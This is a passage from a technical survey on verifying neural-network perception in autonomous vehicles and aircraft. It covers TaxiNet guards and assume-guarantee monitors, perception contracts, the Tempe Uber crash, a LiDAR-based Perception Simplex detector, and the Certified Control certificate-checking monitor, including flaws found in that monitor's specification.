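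Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of internal network activity associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern occurred on 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it enters a fail-safe state.

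| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Test images used | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Distance interval correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading interval correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Heading limit broken within two decisions | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within three decisions | 0.91% | 0.40% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the published probabilities, as in the example above. The guard improves accuracy by only a few points but more than halves the chance of failure, because a failure requires several mistakes in a row and the guard makes each one less likely.

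All these probabilities are estimates from a sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the chance of failure. The tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours, even after they left out errors that never occurred in the data. For instance, the network never read a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right, but zero cases in 2,101 images is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.14 percent. Putting such errors back made very little difference in a three-step trial.

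The method also assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will capture in service, and that the mix of images never changes. Its results don't apply to foggy mornings unless the data included them in the right proportion.

### The weakest assumption

A second method uses no images at all. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, asked what the network would have to do for the aircraft to be safe. They used assume-guarantee reasoning, an old technique for verifying a system in parts. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the safety property. The rule is:

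- if M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A,
- and M₂ satisfies A,
- then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Many assumptions would satisfy the first line, but the useful one is the weakest, which M₂ satisfies exactly when the combined system is safe. The model checker confirmed that the aircraft is safe if the network is always right, but no real network satisfies that assumption. To find the weakest assumption, the algorithm lets the network output anything at any moment, explores everything that M₁ could then do, and removes every sequence of estimates that could end in a violation, leaving the sequences that make up the assumption.

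Suppose the model has three intervals for distance and three for heading, so there are nine possible estimates. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. If the network keeps outputting "left of the line, pointing right", it is wrong every time, but the controller responds by steering straight ahead, so the aircraft stays on the line. The weakest assumption therefore allows this error indefinitely.

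Other errors are dangerous immediately. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right and points more than about 12 degrees to the right, the only acceptable estimates are the three, out of nine, that make the controller turn left. Engineers can test this requirement on single labelled images, and it is easier to meet than requiring the correct interval. If the network met every requirement of this kind on every image, the aircraft would provably be safe. But nobody can prove that the network does, so testing these requirements only shows where it fails.

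The assumption can also run on board as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the network's outputs violate it. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a version that refers only to the network's estimates. This version has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible estimates, it grows to 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

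The monitor can guarantee the aircraft's position from only a stream of possibly wrong estimates because, in this model, the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine exactly where the aircraft goes. The monitor's seven states are the seven safe positions that the aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor does dead reckoning, which means working out the position from the starting point and the commands since then. A real aircraft drifts with wind and tyre slip, which is much of the reason it needs a camera. The proof leaves out this drift, so the guarantee depends on a model of motion in which the aircraft could taxi without a camera.

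The monitor also eventually stops the aircraft. When Păsăreanu and colleagues combined it with TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability of a violation rose towards 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Because the assumption is the weakest possible, every stop within the model prevents a run that would have broken a limit. Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a taxiway, where a pilot can take over, but an airline would not tolerate frequent stops.

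### Perception contracts

A perception contract bounds the network's errors directly. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois introduced the idea in Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, where they called it a safe abstraction. Let x be the true state of the vehicle and e the conditions around it, such as the light and the type of road. Let h(x, e) be what the network reports, g the controller, and f the function that gives the next state. The contract M assigns a set of permitted outputs M(x, e) to each state and condition. It must satisfy two requirements with respect to a set I of safe states:

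- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x, e) for every x in I and every e considered.
- Correctness: for every x in I, every e considered and every z in M(x, e), the next state f(x, g(z)) is also in I.

Conformance means that the network's output is in the permitted set, and correctness means that any output in that set keeps the next state in I. If both hold, I is an invariant, like the condition v² ≤ 2b·d for the braking car.

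A simplified aircraft that only moves sideways shows how the two requirements fit together. It is y metres to the right of the centreline, and the network reports ŷ. At each step the controller corrects half of the reported distance, while wind pushes the aircraft up to 1 metre either way:

y′ = y − ŷ/2 + w, with |w| ≤ 1.

The safe set I is |y| ≤ 8, and the contract permits errors of up to 6 metres, so M(y) = [y − 6, y + 6]. Write ŷ = y + ε with |ε| ≤ 6. Then y′ = y/2 − ε/2 + w, and so

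|y′| ≤ 8/2 + 6/2 + 1 = 8.

The aircraft stays within 8 metres as long as the network's error is within 6 metres. TaxiNet's average error of 1.2 metres is far below that limit, but an average is weak evidence of the error on the worst image.

Correctness would still hold under a looser contract that requires only |y − ŷ/2| ≤ 7, which permits any ŷ from 2y − 14 to 2y + 14. When the aircraft is 8 metres to the right, the network may report anything from 2 to 30 metres. Its output must still place the aircraft to the right, but the distance can be far off.

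Hsieh and colleagues computed such contracts automatically. They divided the states into small cells and used linear regression in each cell to find the network's typical bias, such as consistently placing a car too far to the left. An optimiser then searched for the nearest output that would break the invariant, and they set the radius of the permitted set just below that distance. The program checker CBMC verified the controller's C code with the contract in place of the network. Bad training data can make a contract built this way a poor description of the real network, but can't make it unsafe.

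They judged the description by the share of the network's actual outputs that fell inside the contract, using simulations of a lane-keeping car and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. For the car, they used three types of road and two lighting conditions, with at least 300 images per cell to fit the contract. With the finest division into cells, the share was over 90 percent in several cells. It rose further when they tested only two-lane roads, because the network's errors varied less there.

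In other cells the share was close to zero, including those where the car is centred and aligned with its lane. The invariant required that the tracking error, a combination of distance and heading, never increase. When this error is zero, almost any misreading increases it, so the permitted radius shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the states where a car that drives well spends most of its time. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little because the car is in no danger there, which may be true. The simplified aircraft avoids the problem because its invariant only requires it to stay within 8 metres of the line, not to move closer at every step.

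Even a share of 90 percent is low for a safety argument, because at ten images a second, one output a second would on average fall outside the contract. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share as a probability of safety, since they sampled states and conditions uniformly, while in real traffic some are more common than others.

### A stripe mistaken for the centreline

Although correctness is proved, conformance is only inferred from samples. Chakraborty and Bansal searched for TaxiNet's failures in the flight simulator X-Plane and showed how a sample can be misleading. They simulated the camera image and the controller's response at each point on a 101 × 101 × 101 grid of positions and headings on one runway. From these they computed the set of starting states from which the aircraft eventually goes more than 10 metres from the centreline.

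This set was unexpectedly large near one spot on the runway. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point. They needed 145 random simulations on average to find this failure once, so a few dozen would probably have missed it.

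The same start was safe at nine in the evening, because it was too dark for the camera to pick out the marking. Further along, near the left edge, the aircraft was safe in the morning but left the runway at night because the network could not see the centreline. Error rates measured in the morning are therefore wrong for the night, and rates pooled over both are accurate for neither. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's failure rate as a sum over all inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs in operation. Engineers call these weights the operational profile. A claimed failure rate depends on them, so it changes when they do, even if the network stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for learned components,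 and they propose aiming for statistical ones.

The marking also causes trouble because it stays in view. Suppose the simplified aircraft's network mistakes a stripe 7 metres to the right for the centreline, so that it reports ŷ = y − 7, just 1 metre outside the contract. If this happens for a single image while the aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft moves only 4.5 metres off the line, even with the wind pushing it to the right, and the next correct estimate brings it back. But if the mistake persists, the aircraft's distance from the line grows to 4.5, 6.75, 7.9 and then 8.4 metres, and it has left the taxiway after four images.

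The Markov chain cannot represent this because at every step it draws a new error that depends only on the aircraft's true state. That is why we could multiply the probabilities of the three mistakes in the earlier example to get 0.9 percent. If one misleading stripe caused all three, their joint probability could be as high as 17 percent, the probability of the rarest mistake alone (a later section deals with bounds of this kind). The same problem applies to the guard. If each image had an independent 17.9 percent chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would occur about three times in 100 million. But successive images in fog look much alike, so ten rejections in a row could be far more likely than that.

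Pasareanu suggests further guards for such cases in the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, including robustness checks against adversarial images and detectors for images unlike the training data. The talk presents the probabilistic and worst-case analyses side by side. In response to the problem of unrepresentative data, Pasareanu says that a system should be safe at least in the average case. This is a sensible minimum, but meeting it is weak evidence that an aircraft will taxi safely on a runway whose markings are in the wrong place.

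### Contracts on board

A contract M specifies which outputs are acceptable for a given true state. On board, the system has the output and must infer the state. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore used an inverse contract, which takes the network's estimate and returns a set that should contain the true state. They trained a small neural network to produce these sets as ellipsoids and penalised large ones, because a set containing every possible state would always be correct but useless.

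The program with the inverse contract was tested on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 high. If the ellipsoid was too big to fit in the box, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials. Without the inverse contract, the same program acted on its first estimate and failed in nine of ten trials.

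Sun and colleagues also proved a statistical bound on how often the set misses the true value. The bound includes a term that grows with √(p/N), where p is the number of parameters and N the number of training samples. The trained network has more than 8,000 parameters but only 5,000 samples, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful, and the tests are the main evidence. The set missed the true value in 0.19 percent of tests when the camera's delay was the same as in training, and the rate rose to 11.05 percent as the delay lengthened. So the inverse contract, like the network it describes, can become less accurate when conditions differ from those in its training data.

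Another approach is to estimate during operation whether a proof's assumptions still hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) start with a system verified under explicit assumptions, for instance about sensor noise and the vehicle's dynamics. For each assumption, they build a monitor that outputs a probability that the assumption holds, then combine the outputs into one figure for the whole proof. If two assumptions are both necessary and each monitor outputs 0.9, multiplying gives 0.81. In tests on a simulated mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined figure predicted safety violations better than any single monitor.

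The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the assumptions hold in about 81 percent of the cases where the monitor reports 0.81. Ruchkin and colleagues pay special attention to overconfidence, since a false alarm is safer than a missed one. They prove limits on the error of the combined figure, but they treat the assumptions as conditionally independent, which is doubtful because one patch of fog can break several at once. Even a calibrated figure tracks safety only if breaking an assumption usually leads to an accident. The weakest assumption for TaxiNet has this property by construction, but the 6-metre contract lacks it because an aircraft near the centreline stays safe despite much larger errors. A monitor for that contract would therefore often raise false alarms.

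*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) goes further and changes the estimate before it reaches the controller. Under the contract, an output z could have come from any state in {x : z ∈ M(x)}, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous of these states. If the car ahead could be anywhere between 20 and 30 metres away, the controller assumes 20. The paper proves that this keeps the vehicle safe as long as the network conforms to the contract and a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

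They tried it on simulated cruise control with lane keeping, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and made journeys only 2.8 percent longer on average. It made all nine scenarios safe in the lightest of the five kinds of bad weather, and five of the nine in the heaviest.

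Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to states that the computed set had left out. They had trained another neural network to produce this set instead of deriving it from a proved contract, and on test data the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. This second network is therefore part of the trusted computing base. The correction's success also depended heavily on the controller. Each controller faced 15 bad-weather scenarios, and the correction rescued all 15 for the one with the simplest steering rule but only 6 for one based on Pure Pursuit, a common path-following method.

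## A second, simpler obstacle detector for self-driving cars

Safety margins and perception contracts deal with a network that reports an obstacle in slightly the wrong place. They can't correct a report that the network never made. A group at the University of Illinois, which includes Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, therefore gave the car a second detector. The neural network goes on driving, while a much simpler program checks whether something solid stands in the path and brakes if the network has missed it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, describe the whole system, and Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analyse the detector. (This is Ayoosh Bansal, not the co-author of the TaxiNet study.)

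They chose this fault after reviewing four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the car had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. The fourth happened in Tempe, Arizona.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named this as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also includes a log of how the software classified her:

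| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between both of these |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
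| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s when its radar and laser sensors first detected her, roughly 100 m away. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software was allowed to use, it could have stopped in under 30 m. But the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then, by design, did nothing for a second. Uber had added this "action suppression" to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. By then braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the designers had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make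 a collision less severe. The software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Constant braking at 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. The car could not do this, because Uber had also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

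Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walk. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, which gave her time to get clear in 17 of the variations. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the stated top speed for the pedestrian function. The simulation is still good evidence that a separate braking system would have helped. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on priorities for the brakes, and kept the Volvo system on when testing resumed that December.

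### Finding obstacles by slope

The Illinois group's second detector uses an existing program called Depth Clustering, which processes readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with rotating lasers. The lasers sit one above another at fixed angles, so each step of the rotation produces a column of points that starts on the road near the car and runs outwards. The program assumes that the lowest point is on the road. For each later point it calculates the slope of the line from the point before,

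α = arctan(Δz/Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road α is 0°, and on the back of a truck it is 90°. If α changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the program marks the new point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. Later steps group the marked points into boxes.

The detector does not identify the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues argue that avoiding a collision requires only the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. If the detector underestimates the distance, the car brakes unnecessarily. Overestimating it is dangerous, so they limit the overestimate, in their tests to 10 cm plus 5 percent of the true distance.

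They could then prove which obstacles the program always finds. Two laser hits on an upright surface are enough, because the slope changes first from 0° to some angle α and then from α to 90°. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart, they are 17 cm apart vertically at 50 m, so at least two hit any upright obstacle taller than 35 cm. A single hit is also enough if it is high enough above the road. Bansal and colleagues extended the analysis to leaning surfaces, obstacles with a gap underneath, sloping roads and small measurement errors. For the LiDAR used in a public dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, the minimum height that guarantees detection stays below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

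The proof depends on three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range returns a signal. Fog, rain and dust can prevent this, and so can very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough not to fit between beams, which at 75 m means about 17 cm.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. This leaves out anything closer than 6.7 m, which other sensors must cover.

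It also covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The full program filters out noise as well, and nobody has proved that the filter never removes a real obstacle.

### From detection range to speed limit

Let D be the distance within which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. The car brakes at a rate a after a delay L. To stop for an obstacle that first becomes detectable at D, its speed v must satisfy v·L + v²/(2a) ≤ D, and so

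v ≤ √((a·L)² + 2a·D) − a·L.

The braking rule for the learned controller compared the speed with a measured distance. Here the car must always assume that an undetected obstacle may be just beyond D, so it has to keep to the limit even when the road looks empty.

Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, for a simulated car with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, facing obstacles at least 0.75 m high, about the height of a saloon car's rear. This limit implies that D is only about 21 m, far less than the LiDAR's 100 m range, because the 32 beams are widely spaced. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the limit would fall to 11 m/s. The assumed delay is close to the average they measured, but the theorem requires the worst case. The worst cases add up to 0.048 s, which lowers the limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

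Under the theorem, a car travelling below this speed never hits a stationary obstacle of the required height that the network has failed to detect. This result doesn't depend on the network's error rate. Assumption A of the conditional guarantee now concerns weather, brakes, delays and obstacle sizes, which engineers can measure without knowing anything about the network. This makes the guarantee better than a perception contract for this one kind of failure.

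### Real sensor data and injected faults

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the proof to apply. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them and left 163 for inspection by hand. The researchers attributed 153 of these to labels that were larger than the obstacle or out of place. The other 10 were consecutive frames of one vehicle that the program had split into two boxes. The researchers concluded that the detector had missed no obstacles. The count includes the same vehicles in successive frames, so this is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate successes would be, and the test did not cover rain.

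Tests of the complete system used a driving simulator and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car started 10 to 100 m from a stopped vehicle at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. The 2,400 runs compared three set-ups: Apollo alone, a car that braked from the first instant, and the full system with the stopped vehicle deleted from the list of objects that Apollo sends to the safety program. Below 17.71 m/s, the full system got the same results as immediate braking, even with the vehicle deleted. Some of these runs still ended in a crash because the car started too close to stop in time.

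Above the limit, the full system crashed more often than the car that braked immediately. It still stopped safely in some runs, partly because the LiDAR can detect obstacles beyond the guaranteed distance and partly because false alarms had already slowed the car.

### Obstacles the network has already listed

The safety program brakes only if no object on the network's list covers the obstacle and the obstacle could be in the car's way before the car can stop. If the network has listed the obstacle, the program leaves the response to the driving software, even if the software then drives the car into it.

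Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The program brakes until the network detects the deer and then releases the brakes, even if the car will hit it. Hitting the deer may be better than causing a collision with another car, but the program cannot determine which is worse because it cannot tell a deer from a truck.

But this makes Tempe an awkward example for their design. They count it as a case in which the software ignored a pedestrian's existence, whereas the NTSB's log shows that the software tracked an object in her position until the crash. It was wrong about what she was and where she was going. Under the published logic, the safety program would probably have found her on the list and not braked. The theorem would not have applied either, because she was moving. Volvo's system would have braked without using Uber's list, so Tempe is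 a strong argument for an independent braking system, and a weaker one for a program that only looks for missing entries.

The detector also discards a lot of information, so it cannot tell whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. A person lying in the road is lower than the 0.75 m height assumed in the simulation, so covering that case would require a lower speed or a denser LiDAR. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal cannot distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. The next section discusses the argument that no detector simple enough to verify can be good enough.

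### Failures that both detectors share

If a network misses an obstacle with probability p and a second detector misses it with probability q, it is tempting to multiply them. That is correct only if the failures are independent. Otherwise all we know is that

P(both miss) ≤ min(p, q),

the bound behind the 17 percent for the aircraft's three successive mistakes.

Weather alone can make the product of the two miss rates badly wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of obstacles appear in fog. The network misses 5 percent of those and 0.05 percent of the rest, while the LiDAR program misses 1 percent in fog and none elsewhere. Overall, the network misses about one obstacle in 1,000 and the LiDAR program one in 10,000, so multiplying gives a joint miss rate of one in 10 million. But all the joint misses happen in fog, and if the two detectors' misses there are independent, the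 true rate is one in 200,000, or 50 times as high.

Real fog could be worse. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, which would reduce the simulated sensor's range to 10 m or 1 m. The speed limit would drop to about 12 m/s with a 10 m range, and the proof wouldn't cover any speed with a 1 m range because the lowest beam first hits the road 3.9 m away. The car would therefore have to measure the visibility and slow down accordingly, a problem the researchers leave to other work.

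Separate sensors reduce the overlap between the two controllers. Nesti and colleagues, who also built a small rover, send its camera images only to the neural controller and its LiDAR readings only to the safe one. But both controllers still depend on the same brakes, and Perception Simplex assumes that the brakes work. In Tempe, two companies switched off one of the systems because the two shared a brake module and a radio band.

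### Air taxis and lane markings

Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, adapted the design to an air taxi that descends with a LiDAR underneath and stops to hover if the network has missed something below. A fixed limit on descent speed has to allow for the weakest possible braking, which they put at 1.34 m/s² with wind, a full load and two failed engines, compared with 4.69 m/s² in ideal conditions. They replaced the fixed braking value with a continuous estimate from the flight controller, and a simulated landing from a height of 100 m then took 34 percent less time when nothing was in the way. None of the simulated landings ended in a collision, though the simulation contained no neural network and treated every obstacle as one a network had missed.

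The faster landing weakens the guarantee. If an engine fails during a fast descent, the permitted speed drops immediately, but the aircraft takes time to slow down. Until it does, it may be unable to stop within the detection range. An aircraft that hovers above an obstacle the network keeps missing also needs a human to land it.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce unnecessary braking, still assuming stationary obstacles. The safety program first sends the missed obstacle's position to the driving software so that it can make a new plan. The safety program brakes only if the new plan fails the same safety check. The proof still holds because the check applies to every plan, whatever its source.

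In their other, riskier change, the safety program uses the neural network's lane markings to decide how to react. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid safety programs from relying on unverified outputs like these. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Under that condition, the car still brakes if only obstacle detection fails.

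When a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together, the new design is less safe than the 2022 design. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone leads the driving software into an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle alone does so, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety program. The probability of an unsafe action is then f₁ for the 2022 design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for the new one. If f₁ is 0.1 and the others are 0.5, this probability is 10 percent for the 2022 design, 32.5 percent for the new one, and 55 percent for a car without any safety program. Bansal and colleagues point out that neither design guarantees anything in this case, and that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

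How much this matters depends on how often the two errors occur together, and two functions can fail together even if neither feeds into the other. In the implementation, a single network, TransFuser++, produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data. Low sun might hide both the lane markings and a parked car from the network. The LiDAR program would still detect the car, but with the lanes in the wrong place, it might judge the car to be in the next lane and only release the accelerator, whereas the 2022 version would have braked.

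## A car monitor that checks evidence instead of perceiving

The second detector in Perception Simplex interprets LiDAR readings itself, so its proof holds only where a simple interpretation is good enough. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), from a group at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, describes a monitor that leaves the interpretation to the software it guards. The car's unverified perception and planning software must send the monitor a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe and, where necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the software can select real readings but can't fabricate them. The monitor runs a few fixed checks on the certificate and brakes if any of them fails.

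The design works because evidence is often much harder to find than to check. Lampson and colleagues relied on this difference to keep the search for access rights out of the TCB, and programs that check mathematical proofs rely on it too. Applying the same approach to perception would shrink the TCB to the monitor, the sensors, and the low-level controls for steering and braking.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

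Jackson and colleagues first considered a monitor with its own simplified perception, and gave up on it. They argue that a good monitor needs three properties:

- It is verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for a proof or exhaustive tests.
- It is tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action would be dangerous.
- It is sensitive, meaning that it prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions and does not just make them less severe.

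A monitor can be verifiable and sensitive if it never lets the car move, or verifiable and tolerant if it never intervenes. Being both sensitive and tolerant seems to require sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify. The main example is snow, where some LiDAR beams bounce off flakes close to the car. A monitor that brakes whenever a few readings are close will brake on an empty road, while one that waits until a tenth of them are close may miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would solve this, but it would also need to be verified.

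The Illinois group's detector is a good test of this argument. The proof by Bansal and colleagues assumes clear air, so it doesn't cover falling snow. A snowflake above the road changes the slope between neighbouring points much as a bumper does, so in snow the program must either brake for it or rely on an unverified noise filter. The detector avoids that choice by limiting its guarantee to clear air. A taxi service in Phoenix could probably accept this limit, but it would be unacceptable in Oslo, where snow is common.

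### The LiDAR certificate

The group's main example is a certificate for continuing straight ahead. A LiDAR reading from 50 m away is evidence that nothing solid stands between the sensor and that point, because an obstacle would have reflected the beam sooner. If enough of these clear lines are packed closely together, no obstacle could fit between them. The controller can leave out readings from snowflakes, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise snow.

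Let D be the car's stopping distance. The monitor projects every reading onto an imaginary upright plane across the road at distance D. A reading at forward distance f, sideways position x and height y, all measured from the sensor, lands on the plane at (x·D/f, y·D/f). The readings come in horizontal rows, and the controller states a nominal height for each row. The monitor then makes three checks:

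- Distance: every reading comes from at least D ahead.
- Spread: each row extends across the whole lane, and the rows extend from the top to the bottom of the space the car needs.
- Density: neighbouring readings in a row are at most W apart, the nominal heights of neighbouring rows are at most U apart, and no reading is more than R above or below its row's nominal height.

Suppose a certificate passes, but an obstacle stands closer than D. From the sensor, the obstacle hides a patch of the plane at least as large as itself. Suppose this patch contains a rectangle wider than W and taller than U + 2R. Trimming R from both the top and bottom of the rectangle leaves a band taller than U, so at least one nominal row height falls inside it. Every reading in that row then lies between the rectangle's top and bottom. Because the rectangle is wider than W, at least one of those readings also lies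 between its sides. The beam for that reading would have had to pass through the obstacle to reach a point beyond D, which is impossible, so no such obstacle exists.

Suppose a car needs 12 m to stop and a mailbox 25 cm wide and 1 m tall stands 10 m ahead. The mailbox comes from *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020), a thesis from the same project. Let W be 11 cm, U 42 cm and R 5 cm, so that the largest permitted gap is 11 cm by 52 cm. The mailbox hides a patch of 30 cm by 1.2 m on the plane. If the controller includes a reading from the mailbox, the certificate fails the distance check. If it leaves out all such readings, the rows that cross the mailbox have gaps of at least 30 cm and fail the density check. If it ends those rows at the mailbox, they fail the spread check. Invented readings would have no valid signature. A post 8 cm wide would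 go unnoticed, because it hides a strip only 9.6 cm wide, which is under the 11 cm limit.

The gaps widen with distance. Richmond calculated that, with roughly the same angle between readings, the check rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph, which covers a car but not a motorcycle. The vertical gaps are a bigger problem because the LiDAR on the test car had only 16 rows. If 16 rows span 30 degrees, neighbouring rows are 2 degrees apart, or 3.4 m at that distance, and a car fits between them.

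The checked region is also a pyramid, with its tip at the sensor and its base across the lane at distance D, so halfway along it is only half as wide as the lane. A stationary obstacle has to pass through the full-width base as the car approaches, so a steady stream of certificates would detect it there. But a pedestrian who steps into the edge of the lane 6 m ahead of the car in the example is outside the pyramid.

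### Thirty-two lines and what was proved about them

Jackson and colleagues verified a monitor with 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 on the controller's side. General-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines and the group wrote only 98 to build certificates, so the ratio is less impressive than it looks. The gap would be far larger if the controller used neural networks.

They proved by hand that the 32 lines meet their specification, writing down what is true before and after each loop. This is much weaker than VeriPhy's chain of machine-checked proofs down to machine code. The model car ran an earlier version of the monitor, and the listing in the proof uses operators such as `&&` that Python, the language of the experiments, does not have. The automatic solver Z3 confirmed the one-dimensional part of the geometric argument, that a segment longer than the permitted gap must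 contain a reading, separately for each number of readings from 3 to 99.

The argument linking the specification to the real road contains two mistakes that these checks could not catch. One is the vertical limit, which Jackson and colleagues set at U + R. The gap between two rows can reach U + 2R, because one row can deviate upwards while the row below it deviates downwards.

The other mistake is more serious. The specification doesn't require the list of rows to be as long as the list of nominal heights. A malicious controller could send two heights, one above the required space and one below it, and no LiDAR readings at all. Every check would pass, because any statement about all the readings in an empty list is true. The hand proof remains valid, since the code does what the specification requires. Adding a line that compares the lengths of the two lists would fix this.

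The monitor must also get D, W, U and R from a source the controller can't alter, although the paper lists them among the certificate's parameters. A controller free to choose W could make it as wide as the road.

### Confetti, cables and the need for a certificate

The group tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped paper confetti in front of it to simulate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the road beyond was clear. They then made the filter too aggressive, so that it also removed some plastic cables representing fallen branches. The missing readings left gaps in the certificate, and the monitor rejected it. These were demonstrations on a single car, without error rates. The car had no accurate speed measurement, so the monitor always used the car's top speed.

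Richmond also measured how much time the certificate saves. The controller reduced a full scan of more than 25,000 readings to about 70, which cut the monitor's checking time from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds. The verdict was the same with both sets of readings.

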